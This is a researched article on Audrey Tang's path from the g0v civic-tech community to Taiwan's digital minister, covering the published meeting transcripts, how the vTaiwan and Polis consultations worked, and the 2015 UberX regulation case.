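# Audrey Tang's path from g0v hacker to Taiwan's Digital Minister

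## From g0v to the cabinet, 2012 to 2016

Audrey Tang, born in 1981, is a Taiwanese free-software programmer who has held three public offices without belonging to a political party. Tang, who accepts any pronoun, joined the Executive Yuan (Taiwan's cabinet and its agencies) on 1 October 2016 as a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member who coordinates policy across ministries without heading one. They were the first minister of the new Ministry of Digital Affairs from 27 August 2022 to 20 May 2024, and have been an ambassador-at-large since October 2024. Tang started out in g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a volunteer community that builds open-source alternatives to government websites and provided the internet link for an occupation of parliament in 2014. Interest abroad came partly from this background and partly from later events. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) lists articles in Wired,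 MIT Technology Review and Slate about vTaiwan, the consultation process that g0v volunteers built at a minister's request. Creative Commons' *Audrey Tang Digital Minister of Taiwan* (2021) credited Taiwan's success in the pandemic in significant part to open data and crowdsourced information.

Most of the detail on the years before 2016 comes from Tang's interviews and from documents that g0v participants wrote together. Outside accounts are fewer and sometimes wrong. For example, European Democracy Hub wrongly calls Tang a co-founder of g0v in an otherwise useful case study.

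### Free software and the founding of g0v

Tang left regular schooling at 14, taught themself and started work early. They are known as a programmer for their work on the programming language Perl and for starting and leading Pugs, a project to implement Perl 6 with volunteers from the Perl and Haskell language communities. George Washington University's *《東亞熱點》對談* (2020), a radio conversation with Tang, also mentions EtherCalc, which Tang developed with the software designer Dan Bricklin. It is an online spreadsheet that many people can edit at once.

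Volunteers in such projects take no orders, so they need another way to decide what to do. Some months before the cabinet post came up, Tang described their approach to Frenkiel (2016), in *Civic Hacking and our Political Future*, and named the custom of the engineers who set internet standards as the strongest influence on their thinking. Someone proposes an idea, people who find it good build on it, and the group goes ahead without a vote once it has "rough consensus", an agreement on the general direction that leaves the details open to revision.

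g0v grew out of two irritations in the autumn of 2012, which g0v's own history of its first year recounts. On 16 October the Ministry of the Interior opened a website of property sale prices that barely worked for the rest of the month. Within three days four Google engineers in Taiwan had put the same data on a map that did work. The press made much of the map's budget of NT$500, relations with the ministry soured, and in November the ministry replaced all street addresses with image files, which made the data far harder to copy. The map closed soon afterwards. Meanwhile the government was running a 40-second advertisement for an economic plan, whose message was that the plan was too complex to explain.

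The advertisement went back on air just before Yahoo Open Hack Day, a 24-hour programming contest with 64 teams. One team dropped its online shopping project in anger and built a picture of the national budget instead. It showed each agency's spending as a shape of proportional size, and visitors could rate an item's usefulness or call for its removal. The four team members were Kao Chia-liang (known as CL Kao), Wu Tai-hui (Kirby Wu), Chen Hsueh-yi and Kuo Chia-yu, according to *TAHR-PAS* (Tang, 2013), the Chinese draft of the first-year history. They won NT$50,000.

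Kao then registered the domain g0v.tw. Taiwanese government addresses end in gov.tw, so replacing the "o" with a zero leads to the citizens' version of a site, if one exists. The four spent the prize money on a hackathon, where volunteers propose projects and build first versions. It took place on 1 December 2012 at Academia Sinica, the national academy, and filled an 80-seat hall. g0v has held hackathons about every two months since. Tang told Schneider (2019), in *Audrey Tang Discusses Taiwan's Digital Politics*, that they joined g0v in early 2013, after the first hackathon.

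The community's customs took shape in those first months. At a developers' conference in spring 2013, Kirby Wu set out its working principles: each project is independent, no individual represents g0v, government data should be easy to reach, and all work carries an open licence so that others can continue it. Participants recruit others with the motto that anyone who asks why nobody is doing something is that "nobody". They also speak of "forking" the government, borrowing the programmers' term for copying a project and developing it in a new direction.

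Wu and Tang both argued at that conference for what they called a standby government, which forks a public service, improves it and lets officials adopt the result. Open licences make this possible, and contributors to some projects gave up copyright altogether. Tang told Apolitical, a news site for public servants, that because of this the government simply "merged things right back in". The budget site followed this course slowly, with help from elections. According to European Democracy Hub, the independent politician Ko Wen-je won the Taipei mayoralty in 2014 and invited g0v participants onto a task force, after which the city launched its own budget visualisation. The national government did the same after the ruling party changed in 2016.

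### A dictionary as the worked example

Moedict, the project Tang was most involved in, shows the method and its limits better than the budget site does. The Ministry of Education's standard dictionary of Mandarin holds more than 160,000 entries. Its website had hardly changed since its launch in 1996 and did not work on mobile phones, and the ministry forbade redistribution. On the eve of the January 2013 hackathon, Ping Yeh, an open-source advocate who had moved to the United States, published an appeal to free the data. More than 30 people worked on it through the night, and by the next day they had published the whole dictionary in machine-readable form, along with prototype websites and apps. Tang has since called Moedict a project they "personally founded", but the first-year history, most of which Tang drafted, credits Yeh with the initiative and the team with the work.

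The volunteers remembered what had happened to the property map and prepared a legal defence. They claimed fair use under Article 50 of the Copyright Act and kept the project strictly non-profit. They also applied CC0, a declaration by which authors waive their rights in a work, to everything they had added. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Cynthia Wang and Tyng-Ruey Chuang*, Tang explained that dozens of people each downloaded part of the dictionary so that if one of them went to prison, the others could carry on. Copyright violation of this kind was then a crime, and Tang describes the project as civil disobedience. Because CC0 waived even the right to credit, the ministry was free to take the improved version and put its own name on it.

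The ministry said it feared that others would alter the text, for instance by converting it to the simplified characters used in mainland China. After some months it accepted the fair-use claim and helped add its dictionaries of Taiwanese Hokkien and Hakka. By the end of 2013 the app had more than 100,000 regular users. The ministry also got free proofreading from over 500 volunteers, who found problems in more than 4,000 entries, according to European Democracy Hub.

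Adding Hokkien also caused disputes. Some users resented having a "dialect" on their phones, and Hokkien speakers disagreed about how to write the language. Tang wrote programs to convert between the competing spelling systems and helped dissatisfied groups set up their own versions. One of these, iTaigi, let users add modern vocabulary and became popular.

The volunteers won only half of what they wanted on the licence. Since 2015 the ministry has offered the data for download under terms that allow copying but forbid changes to the definitions. Some g0v participants wanted a law requiring fully open licences, but the effort failed. Tang's explanation is that the ministry would take the blame for a bad fork, while the makers of a good one would take the credit. The objection is reasonable, and giving up attribution does not answer it, since a fork may still name the ministry as its source.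 Copying a dictionary also costs the ministry almost nothing, and Tang conceded to Wang that this kind of bargaining gets harder when the resource is scarce, as it is in most government decisions.

### The Sunflower Movement

On 18 March 2014 protesters broke into the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, to stop a services trade agreement with China that the government was trying to pass without substantial debate. They stayed for 23 days. g0v had had a rehearsal of sorts ten days before the break-in, when a team that ran the cables, power and radio links at large open-source conferences supported an anti-nuclear march. Because the weather was bad, more people watched the live broadcast than gathered at the stage.

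Tang calls themself "one small petal" of the movement. On the evening before the break-in they helped connect a live stream from the street, then went home. Other g0v participants filmed the entry, and Tang told Schneider that this footage later contradicted reports of a violent mob. The occupied chamber lacked the bandwidth for live video, so Tang carried in Ethernet cables. Hardly anyone had time to watch the broadcasts, so volunteers organised typists to take down the proceedings in a shared online document, and projectors in the surrounding streets showed the video and text together. The broadcasts and note-taking also covered the debates that some twenty NGOs were holding outside on parts of the agreement. A separate website let people enter a company number or a line of business to see how the agreement would affect it.

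Tang presents all of this as a neutral service, like that of the volunteer lawyers and doctors on the site, and adds that g0v also helped counter-protesters broadcast. But European Democracy Hub writes of g0v's "oppositional stance" and mentions tools for monitoring the police and distributing donations, while Participedia counts g0v among the movement's organisers. g0v's own history records that in 2013 its designers had worked with civic groups on illustrations about the "black-box" agreement. Some of the people running the network had already taken a side, though it may well have been open to every side.

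Tang also told Frenkiel that constant filming limited violence by calming both protesters and police, and contrasted the parliament with the brief occupation of the Executive Yuan, where people behaved very differently. That is plausible, but Tang says in the same interview that the parliament building was very difficult to attack, which would have kept things quieter even without the filming.

The effect on g0v itself is clearer. Its Facebook page had passed 10,000 likes in August 2013. By July 2014, according to g0v's *Questions for TechPresident Article* (2014), it had more than 81,000 subscribers.

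### From adviser to minister

The ruling party, the Kuomintang, did badly in the local elections of November 2014. In December Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio responsible for digital law, came to a g0v hackathon and asked for volunteers to build a platform for "rational discussion and deliberation" of policy that the whole country could join. The result was vTaiwan. Tang worked on it as a project adviser and has described themself as Tsai's "understudy". Tang describes this as part of a wider policy of "reverse mentorship", under which each cabinet member was supposed to recruit one of the occupiers to work alongside them and teach public engagement. Tang also advised an Executive Yuan programme in 2014 and 2015 on adapting the law to the internet, and sat on government committees for open data and the school curriculum.

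The working relationship began under the government that the protesters had opposed, and it continued after the ruling party changed. Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency in 2016, and her premier, Lin Chuan, looked for a minister to handle digital matters. According to g0v's *デジタル政委* (2016) ("Digital Minister"), a Japanese version of a question-and-answer document that Tang and other participants wrote in public that summer, Tang met Lin on 9 August, began to consult friends in the community on 12 August once the duties were clear, and accepted on 15 August. Tang writes that they first asked whether anyone else would take the job, but nobody wanted it and people supported Tang's doing it. Focus Taiwan's *Young minister a bold attempt to solve government problems* (2016) reported that observers saw the choice as an attempt to move digital-economy policy forward.

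Tang described the job as being a servant to the public servants, and did not want to act as one community's insider in government or as the government's publicist online. Tang's working conditions, including the publication of meeting records, followed from the same idea. Until then, civil servants had come to Tang voluntarily, and Tang wanted to keep it that way and avoid behaving like a superior.

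Other participants questioned this. CL Kao asked whether Tang would be accountable to parliament, given that the law does not require ministers without portfolio to answer legislators' questions. Tang replied that they would follow the custom of the chamber when in Taiwan, and offered written exchanges as an alternative. (In 2019 Tang told Schneider that such ministers attend as "moral support" for the premier and need not answer.) Another participant asked what would happen if officials ignored a better procedure. Tang said they would keep offering better ones until officials adopted them willingly. A third found this unclear and asked what Tang would do if no official was willing. Tang conceded that every vTaiwan case so far had depended on officials who volunteered, and said they would accept a refusal in fields such as defence or foreign affairs. Tang added that they would have reason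 to resign if the premier ruled that all major issues were unsuitable for public participation.

### Whether Tang stands for g0v

The friends Tang consulted in August worried mainly about how the appointment would affect a community in which nobody represents anybody else. Tang says the question-and-answer document exists because of this worry. In it, Tang states that they do not speak for g0v, that g0v and the government can communicate without going through them, and that no minister can stop another participant's project, even one that embarrasses the cabinet. One contributor said the document's real use was to keep the new minister under supervision. Participants also pointed out that several of them had already worked in government without the press noticing.

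Press attention to Tang continued. During Tang's term, Apolitical asked g0v questions in an open document where any participant could answer. A contributor called pm5 complained about the public's "fixation" on "au" (Tang's username) and the habit of interpreting g0v through one person's words. Another, chihao, wrote that "g0v is not a person" and has no chief executive. Tang added the last comment, agreeing completely. A third contributor, ael, thought Tang being in office would not change how g0v works, though it might make officials more open.

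The anthropologist Mei-chun Lee gives the community the same priority. Her dissertation, "The 'Nobody' Movement", is about g0v, and she discusses it in *Mei-Chun Lee takes the page 99 test* (Lee 2021). RadicalxChange's announcement of her talk, *The "Nobody" Movement*, lists Tang among the many people the "nobody" philosophy attracted. Lee is an active g0v participant, so this is partly the community's view of itself. But it fits Tang's account of August 2016, in which Tang became the "nobody" who filled a vacant job that no one wanted.

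Before taking office, Tang followed g0v custom and handed the running of vTaiwan's small hackathons to one participant and of the Moedict hackathons to another. Tang could not have passed on the ministerial post in the same way, because the premier, Lin Chuan, who had approached Tang, decided who held it.

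## What Tang's published transcripts show

Tang accepted the post Lin Chuan offered on three conditions, which they call radical transparency, voluntary association and location independence. These mean that Tang publishes a record of the meetings they chair and the visits they receive, neither gives nor takes orders, and can work from anywhere. In a conversation with Priya Menon around 2018, Tang described the conditions as a "compact", a general agreement short of a contract. Menon was preparing a report on government communication for the advertising group WPP. The conversation is on SayIt, the searchable website that holds Tang's transcripts. SayIt is also the main source on how the conditions worked, so most of the evidence comes from Tang.

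### The three conditions at work

Tang told Menon that free-software and internet communities had always made decisions this way. One model Tang named was the constitution of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers maintain. The other was the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body behind the custom of rough consensus. Debian fits the second condition best, since under its constitution nobody has to do any work for the project.

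A minister without portfolio may shape their own office, and Tang built theirs from civil servants on loan, at most one from each of the 32 ministries. In a briefing on SayIt, Tang said there were 22 of them and joked about the Ministry of Defence, which had never sent anyone. Tang did not rank these colleagues or set their pay. They chose their own projects and showed their progress on a public task board, but they still reported to their own ministers.

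In another SayIt transcript, from the spring of 2017, Tang gave the journalist Javier C. Hernández an example of persuasion without orders. Rumours about cabbage stockpiling had spread in the previous typhoon season, and Tang wanted to put production, stocks and market prices on one public web page. Everyone assumed that the agriculture authority would refuse to say how much frozen stock it released each day to steady the price. It agreed to publish the figures a day later, when the releases had already affected the market. Taipei's city government held back its market data at first, and Taichung and Kaohsiung, which had agreed to share theirs, pressed it to give in, so the cooperation was not quite voluntary.

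Tang practised location independence on a regular schedule. Every Wednesday from 10 in the morning to 10 at night, anyone who agreed to a published transcript could walk into Tang's office at the Social Innovation Lab in Taipei and talk to them. Tang mentions social workers and rough sleepers among those welcome. Every other Tuesday or so, Tang travelled to a rural or indigenous area and chaired a discussion there, while officials from 12 ministries sat together in Taipei and answered by video. Other cities also joined by video. Tang compared this to a parliamentary inquiry with local people asking the questions. Because the officials were in the same room, they had to work out answers together instead of sending each other paperwork.

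One such trip was to Hengchun, in the far south, where residents had petitioned for helicopter ambulances because the nearest hospital was 90 minutes away by road. By Tang's account, the discussion uncovered a different problem: people distrusted the local clinicians and equipment, and few doctors and nurses wanted to work there. The government then put money into a large new hospital in the area, which nobody had asked for at the start.

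Tang told Menon that on these travels they act as "a channel". In the briefing they placed themself at "a Lagrange point between the movement and government". In astronomy, a Lagrange point is a place where a small object can hold its position between two large ones. Tang's modest view of a minister's job understates their influence, because the person who chairs the discussion and brings 12 ministries to it affects which problems get attention.

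### From the meeting to the website

Visitors learned the terms before their conversation with Tang began. The terms were set out in two documents, both titled *Principles for Handling Official Visits to Digital Minister, Audrey Tang*. The earlier one came from the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), the small team Tang set up in the Executive Yuan in 2016, and applied to visits that might touch on the private interests of the visitor or someone else. The later one, from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, applies to visitors in general, including companies, journalists and anyone who comes to discuss the ministry's business.

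The Ministry of Digital Affairs sets out the whole procedure in the Chinese text. Someone from the minister's office sits in on every visit. Before it starts, staff must tell the visitor that they will record the conversation and release the record. If the visitor refuses, staff decline the meeting or end it. They record the whole visit in audio or video, and may also transcribe all or part of it. They must publish at least one of the audio, video or transcript. If they publish the transcript, the people present may have ten days to correct it, and staff may remove anything the law requires them to keep secret. Recordings carry a licence that requires later users to name the source. Transcripts carry CC0, the waiver of rights that the Moedict volunteers had applied to their work on the dictionary.

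If a visitor asks for something outside the legal procedure that might breach a law or a contract, the rules also require staff to record the request in a register at the ministry's ethics office. Staff must either refuse a planned attempt to influence a decision or register it under the Lobbying Act. According to a footnote, the document is a working summary of past experience, is open to revision, and does not have the force of a regulation.

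Tang could state the terms in one sentence, as they did in 2023 at the start of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Martina Larkin*, of the American non-profit Project Liberty. Internal meetings followed the same procedure, with ten working days for corrections. On 5 January 2018, according to SayIt, Tang told a meeting on companies founded by associations for social purposes that its transcript would be published on those terms. Some internal meetings became public while the policy was still undecided. Tang recalled on SayIt that for one policy, which ranged from school classes to military service and tax breaks, all the ministries agreed to publish their discussions before settling on a direction.

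Some errors remain in the transcripts after ten days of correction. In the published texts of both the Larkin conversation and the briefing about Tang's office, Tang speaks of publishing or contributing to "the comments", where Tang almost certainly said "the commons".

Tang explained on SayIt that Taiwan's freedom-of-information law treats drafting-stage material as confidential but has an "escape clause" that lets officials disclose it for the public good. Tang made disclosure under this clause a working condition. They gave Hernández a simpler account, in which the 2005 law opens everything except trade secrets, national security and private data. That account omits the exception for drafts, which matters most for internal meetings. The clause permits disclosure but does not require it, so a minister can also lawfully keep such discussions closed.

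The CC0 waiver lets other people use the transcripts without asking. For example, *chinese-speech-corpus* (zake7749, 2023) lists 1,739 transcripts in Chinese, all taken from SayIt and meant for software that handles conversation. The dataset was first posted on 21 August 2023 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

### The size of the archive

The best-known count comes from an undated remark by Tang on SayIt, probably made between 2018 and early 2021. Tang said that since becoming digital minister they had talked with 4,700 people in more than 1,000 meetings, with 200,000 speeches. A "speech" on SayIt is one person's turn in a conversation, so the meetings averaged somewhat under 200 turns each.

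By March 2026 the archive had moved to a successor site, which Tang maintains with Bestian Tang. SayIt's *Transcript* puts the archive at roughly 2,000 files from 2015 onwards, and anyone may propose a correction. The files include speeches and magazine columns, the earliest date from before Tang took office, and the English and Chinese versions of a conversation are separate files, so the total does not show that the number of meetings had doubled.

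### Tang's case for publishing

Tang conceded on SayIt that a citizen will rarely pick up a long transcript at random. They have in mind journalists and researchers who know what the policy is and want to find out why the government chose it. In another SayIt conversation, Tang said that investigative journalists like the practice most because a full transcript shows them who was in the room and where the ideas came from. Tang also pointed out on SayIt that parliament and the courts already publish their proceedings. The gap is in the administration, where the results of some meetings are binding to a degree but outsiders cannot see how the results were reached.

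The attraction for civil servants was supposed to be practical. Tang told Menon that junior officials need to explain a matter only once, instead of taking 40 phone calls from politicians and reporters. Tang was franker with Hernández, saying they sold officials simpler work rather than open government. For example, courts and prosecutors were still shipping sealed paper files to each other, and neither side wanted to spend an hour scanning to save the other an hour. Tang proposed fast scanners and a procedure that saved both sides time. Tang also made a point of going home by five or six, because staff in Taiwanese ministries tend not to leave before the minister does.

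Tang also argued to officials that the minister normally takes the credit when things go well, and the civil servants take the blame when they do not. A published transcript shows which official had the idea, and Tang made sure that journalists heard the name. If an experiment failed, Tang would take the blame, calling themself the "chief risk absorber".

Tang also expected publication to change how visitors argued. In the briefing, Tang said that one-to-one talks are often about private benefit, but that people argue from the public benefit when they know the public will read their words. That may be so, but a company that learns to argue this way may still want what it wanted before, and the transcript will then make its motives harder to see.

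### What the rule leaves out

The transcript rule covered only one minister, Tang. On SayIt, Tang lists the internal meetings they chair, along with visitors, lobbyists and journalists. Outside descriptions sometimes make the practice sound broader. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, introduced a podcast episode with Tang by referring to "every meeting in which a government official takes part".

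Tang told Hernández that they also met the other ministers without portfolio every Monday and the heads of ministries every Thursday, and that there were monthly reviews and meetings with the president. Tang did not claim to publish these. Tang's remark to Menon that they could publish everything they could see was therefore too broad, unless Tang meant only the meetings under their control. A reader of SayIt can follow how a proposal reached the cabinet, but usually can't see what happened to it there.

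The visit rules also exempt elected politicians, civil servants and foreign diplomats who come on official business or as a courtesy. A legislator who visited on official business and spoke in favor of a company would not be recorded, although the lobbying law might still apply.

Tang gave up access to state secrets as part of the arrangement, which kept publishing transcripts simple while they worked on social innovation and petitions. By 2023 they were describing themself to Larkin as head of national cybersecurity, a field in which much has to stay confidential. A minister in that position can hardly publish everything they see, and the ministry's rules allow staff to remove legally secret content.

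Another weakness is that participants can edit a transcript before publication, and the ministry's rules don't require them to mark what they changed. They may need to correct names and misheard words, and fewer people might agree to take part if they couldn't edit. The full recording would reveal a deletion, but staff may withhold the recording if they publish the transcript.

As evidence of the benefits, Tang offers no count of phone calls saved and no survey of the officials who supposedly received the credit. Readers can, however, check some of Tang's statements in the transcripts against others. Tang told Hernández that there had been "no resistance" to opening up government data, shortly after describing how Taipei had resisted releasing its market prices.

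### Evidence from the US Federal Reserve

Economists have studied in other settings whether people speak differently when they know that others will read the transcript. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used the records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Its staff had long taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 members learned that typed transcripts had survived, and the committee soon agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers therefore have a word-for-word record of the same committee from before and after its members knew they were speaking for publication.

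Hansen and colleagues ran the transcripts from Alan Greenspan's years as chairman, 1987 to 2006, through a program that sorts words into topics. They compared newer members with longer-serving ones, reasoning that newcomers have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publication. A simple before-and-after comparison would prove little because many other things changed over those years.

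The newcomers reacted in two ways. They covered more topics and cited more data when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests better preparation. They also took less part in the debate over the interest-rate decision, which suggests conformity. To compare the two effects, the economists measured how often colleagues later took up the topics a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, so the gain from preparation seems to have outweighed the loss from conformity.

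This gives some support to Tang's belief that publication can improve a discussion. It also suggests that junior civil servants, whom Tang wanted to help, might fall silent, because like the committee's newcomers they have the most to lose from a badly chosen remark. The comparison is weaker in other respects. The committee's members were senior economists and bankers with a vote or the prospect of one, and they knew the public would wait five years to read their words. Tang's participants saw their words online within weeks, but they could correct them first, which probably made them less guarded. The test would be hard to repeat in Taiwan because it requires transcripts of similar meetings whose participants thought no record would survive.

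The archive does contain some unguarded talk. According to SayIt, staff at the first meeting of the Ministry of Digital Affairs on 29 September 2022 discussed which answers to legislators to put on the ministry's website. An official, Lee Huai-jen, suggested starting with questions that the press had already reported, and someone warned that legislators would complain if their questions were missing. The group leaned towards holding back very specific requests for information. Tang asked what would happen if three or four legislators wanted the same thing, and was told that those would be posted. Officials performing for the public would probably have avoided the subject.

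### At the ministry, and after Tang left it

Once Tang had a ministry to run, their radical transparency extended to the ministry meetings they chaired. SayIt has a turn-by-turn transcript of the first one, and the meetings continued about once a month. In April 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs listed a transcript of the eighteenth, held on 28 March, alongside transcripts of press conferences and of conversations with Stanford students, the Human Rights Foundation and others. It also published *Conversation with OpenAI*, in which Tang and the company's staff discussed how the public could have a say over AI.

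The change came quickly after Tang left on 20 May 2024. Their successor, Huang Yen-nun, held a first meeting of department heads on 5 June. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第1次主管會議紀錄* (2024) ("Minutes of the First Heads' Meeting") cover the 80-minute meeting in three pages, listing the attendance, agenda and decisions. They record that an amendment to the rules on radio frequencies "passed", but not who spoke for or against it. The next minister, Lin Yi-jing, kept this format, as the ministry's *第23次主管會議紀錄* (2026) and *第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026) show for the meetings of 14 April and 21 May 2026.

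Tang's meetings had a different official name, so the comparison is not exact, but both series were held about once a month and covered the ministry's general business. The later minutes do not show whether Huang or Lin published any conversations with visitors. Neither was required to, since the visit rules had Tang's name in the title and lacked the force of a regulation. The ministry still tells the public what it has decided, but it no longer publishes the discussion at these meetings, which was the part Tang cared about.

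Tang has kept posting to SayIt since leaving the ministry. On 21 September 2026 they posted *BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), which covers an interview with the Japanese programme about whether to slow down AI. It summarises the interview question by question, although the site describes itself as an archive of exact words.

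## What case studies and petition counts show about vTaiwan, Join and the participation officers

Publishing a meeting lets outsiders see how officials reached a decision, but not take part in it. To involve the public in decisions, Tang relied on g0v's vTaiwan consultation process and on Join, the government's own platform, where anyone legally registered in Taiwan can start a petition. There is a large literature on both, much of it by people who worked on them.

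### How vTaiwan and Polis find agreement

The project's website, vTaiwan (2023), divides the process into proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. *vTaiwan* (2016), a draft article by Liz Barry, who spoke at g0v's 2016 conference, describes how this worked in practice. Organisers spread an online survey through Facebook advertisements and interest groups. Scholars and officials responded to the results in a broadcast meeting, and the affected parties then met in person while others followed online. The government was then supposed to act on the points of agreement or explain, point by point, why it could not.

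The first version of vTaiwan ran on an ordinary web forum. Three volunteers moderated it full time, and each topic drew only tens of people on average. g0v co-founder CL Kao then introduced Polis, in which people vote on short statements and cannot reply to one another. Barry credits the switch with a hundredfold rise in participation.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the software's makers, describes how Polis groups participants by their votes. The software starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, a standard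 technique that finds the directions in which the votes differ most. People who voted alike end up close together. The software divides the map into two, three, four and five groups and keeps the division that separates the groups best.

To rank statements, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, using (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 matter only when few people have voted. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, published by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, multiplying the estimates lets even a small group keep a statement from ranking high if its members are united against it.

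The following example is invented. One group has 200 members, the other has 100, and everyone votes.

| Statement | Support in group of 200 | Support in group of 100 | Plain count | Rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 190 of 300 (63%) | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.36 |

Statement A wins a plain count because the larger group likes it so much. Statement B wins when the rates are multiplied.

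vTaiwan's organisers seem to have used a simpler rule in 2015. Tang explained on SayIt that, with two groups, a statement needed as many votes as the whole of the larger group plus half of the smaller one. In the example that would be 250 of 300, or 83%, so neither statement would pass. The larger group cannot supply more votes than it has members, so at least half of the smaller group must always agree. Tang confirmed a threshold of about 80% for the Uber case in written answers to the writer Max Rashbrooke, published as *Questions about Uber*. A post by Tang from 2016, which Nishio excerpts in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, also describes Polis as showing statements by their overall approval rate. The multiplied ranking probably came later.

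### The Uber consultation of 2015

UberX, Uber's cheaper service, used private cars whose drivers had no professional licence. Tang said on SayIt that the drivers also had no passenger insurance and paid no tax, and that taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry in protest. Until then, vTaiwan had depended on all the domestic parties joining a working group, which Tang said did not work for Uber.

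According to Tang, the organisers limited the discussion to private drivers who carry paying passengers without a professional licence, and excluded debate about the sharing economy or Uber as a company. The question on the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX private cars carrying passengers"), was whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. In *Sorting a Public*, an independent study of the voting data, Moats and Tseng object that a yes-or-no question already invites people to split into two camps. A moderator entered the first ten statements on 30 June 2015. Voting opened on 15 July and lasted about a month.

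Sources disagree on how many people took part. Moats and Tseng, using daily records from a Polis data scientist, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 people and nearly 200 statements, with 1,238 people and 98 statements left after filtering. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung reports more than 4,500 people and 145 statements. The lower figures are more reliable, since they come from the voting data and roughly agree.

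The software found four groups on the first day and two by the third, broadly for and against Uber. *à le gouvernement*, Tang's slides for a September 2015 talk in Paris, puts the pro-Uber group at 54% to 56%. But MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes the anti-Uber group as about twice as large as the pro-Uber group. The article may be describing the opening days, because Moats and Tseng also found more people on the side of regulation on day three.

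As the groups tried to win each other's votes, their members wrote statements that both could accept. Tang's slides list six "suggestions" and one "expectation":

- The government should regulate transport fairly and not protect vested interests.
- Uber should find a way of paying tax that convinces the Taiwanese public.
- UberX cars should display their registration and the driver's licence and details, as taxis do.
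- Transport needs stricter checks than most services, like food and medicine.
- Private passenger cars should be registered, carry extra passenger insurance and work no more than two shifts a day.
- Drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms.
- The government should use Uber's arrival to push taxi firms to match its quality.

The last of these had 95% support, according to *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), a repost of a BBC report. Agreement depended largely on wording. Small and colleagues note that the anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve.

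These percentages do not measure public opinion, because participants came through invitations and Facebook advertisements. According to the consultation page, the system was not meant for headcounts. Some of the agreement also means little, since almost nobody opposes fair regulation and each side could define it differently. The limit on shifts is more specific. Tang later described this kind of ride-sharing as "two trips a day", which would have ended full-time UberX driving.

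The organisers and the software also influenced the result. Moats and Tseng found that the moderator deleted four long statements, most of which attacked the government for not enforcing the law, and probably wrote a shorter one to replace them. The shorter statement, that officials should simply stop Uber without asking the public, drew more negative votes than any other. Many statements had supporters in both groups, so Moats and Tseng think the division into camps hid more varied opinions. They accept that their own map may understate the conflict because it uses only positive votes. Figures from Small and colleagues still support their objection: the line between the camps accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the map's other direction for only 6.2%. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found similar problems. The software can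 report only two to five groups, and nobody can reproduce its exact groups from the exported votes. Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis once voting has closed.

### From shared points to taxi rules

On 27 August 2015 the parties met in public. The transcript, *UberX consultation on private vehicle* (2015), lists officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries, Uber's managers and lawyer, the Taiwan Taxi company, the head of a Taipei taxi association, and several academics. Tang presented the results and admitted that some of the shared suggestions contradicted each other. Shareable gives Tang's figure of 1,875 people who "attended", but the transcript mentions almost a hundred online viewers at the start, so Tang's figure may include people who joined or watched later.

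The transport ministry and Uber then each had 15 minutes to speak. The ministry's speaker argued that Taiwan already had too many taxis and that their drivers were poorly paid. He called UberX a high-grade version of the illegal taxis that wait outside stations, because Uber set the fares and assigned the trips. Uber's speaker picked out statements about less waste and more jobs that both groups had supported, and concluded from the survey that Taiwan needed new regulation. Agreement in Polis had not settled the main question of whether Uber was a transport company.

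Tang recalled on SayIt that during the bargaining they asked each party what it would concede and tracked the answers on a whiteboard, like a progress bar. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register, and to review its insurance with the ministry, according to Shareable. Taiwan Taxi promised better service if it could charge more at busy times. On 23 May 2016 the new government pledged to adopt the points of agreement. Under the main rules Barry lists, taxis booked through an app no longer had to be yellow, and high-end app-based taxis could operate if they did not undercut metered fares. The apps had to show the driver's identity, the estimated fare and customer ratings, and companies had to report each ride for tax.

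These rules opened the market to app-based taxis but did not end the dispute with Uber. In November 2016 the transport authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps, and the company appealed to President Tsai Ing-wen in an open letter, as Fortune (2016) reported. A month later Taipei Times (2016) expected Uber to lose many of its drivers under an amended law, and still urged the company to accept regulation, pay tax and insure its passengers. In April 2019, according to SayIt's *Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019), Uber came to Tang about another rule, which separated rental cars from taxis. Taxi drivers had also kept protesting. Tang told Rashbrooke that this was partly because the consultation had left out taxi associations outside Taipei, where UberX was not yet operating.

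### The alcohol bill and the question of binding force

Online alcohol sales were easier to agree on. MIT Technology Review describes about four years of fruitless talks among merchants, online shops and groups worried about children. In March 2016 about 450 people took up the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommended limiting sales to a few platforms, having buyers pay by credit card, and having them collect their purchases at convenience stores, where staff could check their age. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, said the two sides had never engaged with each other's ideas and were mostly willing to give each other what they wanted.

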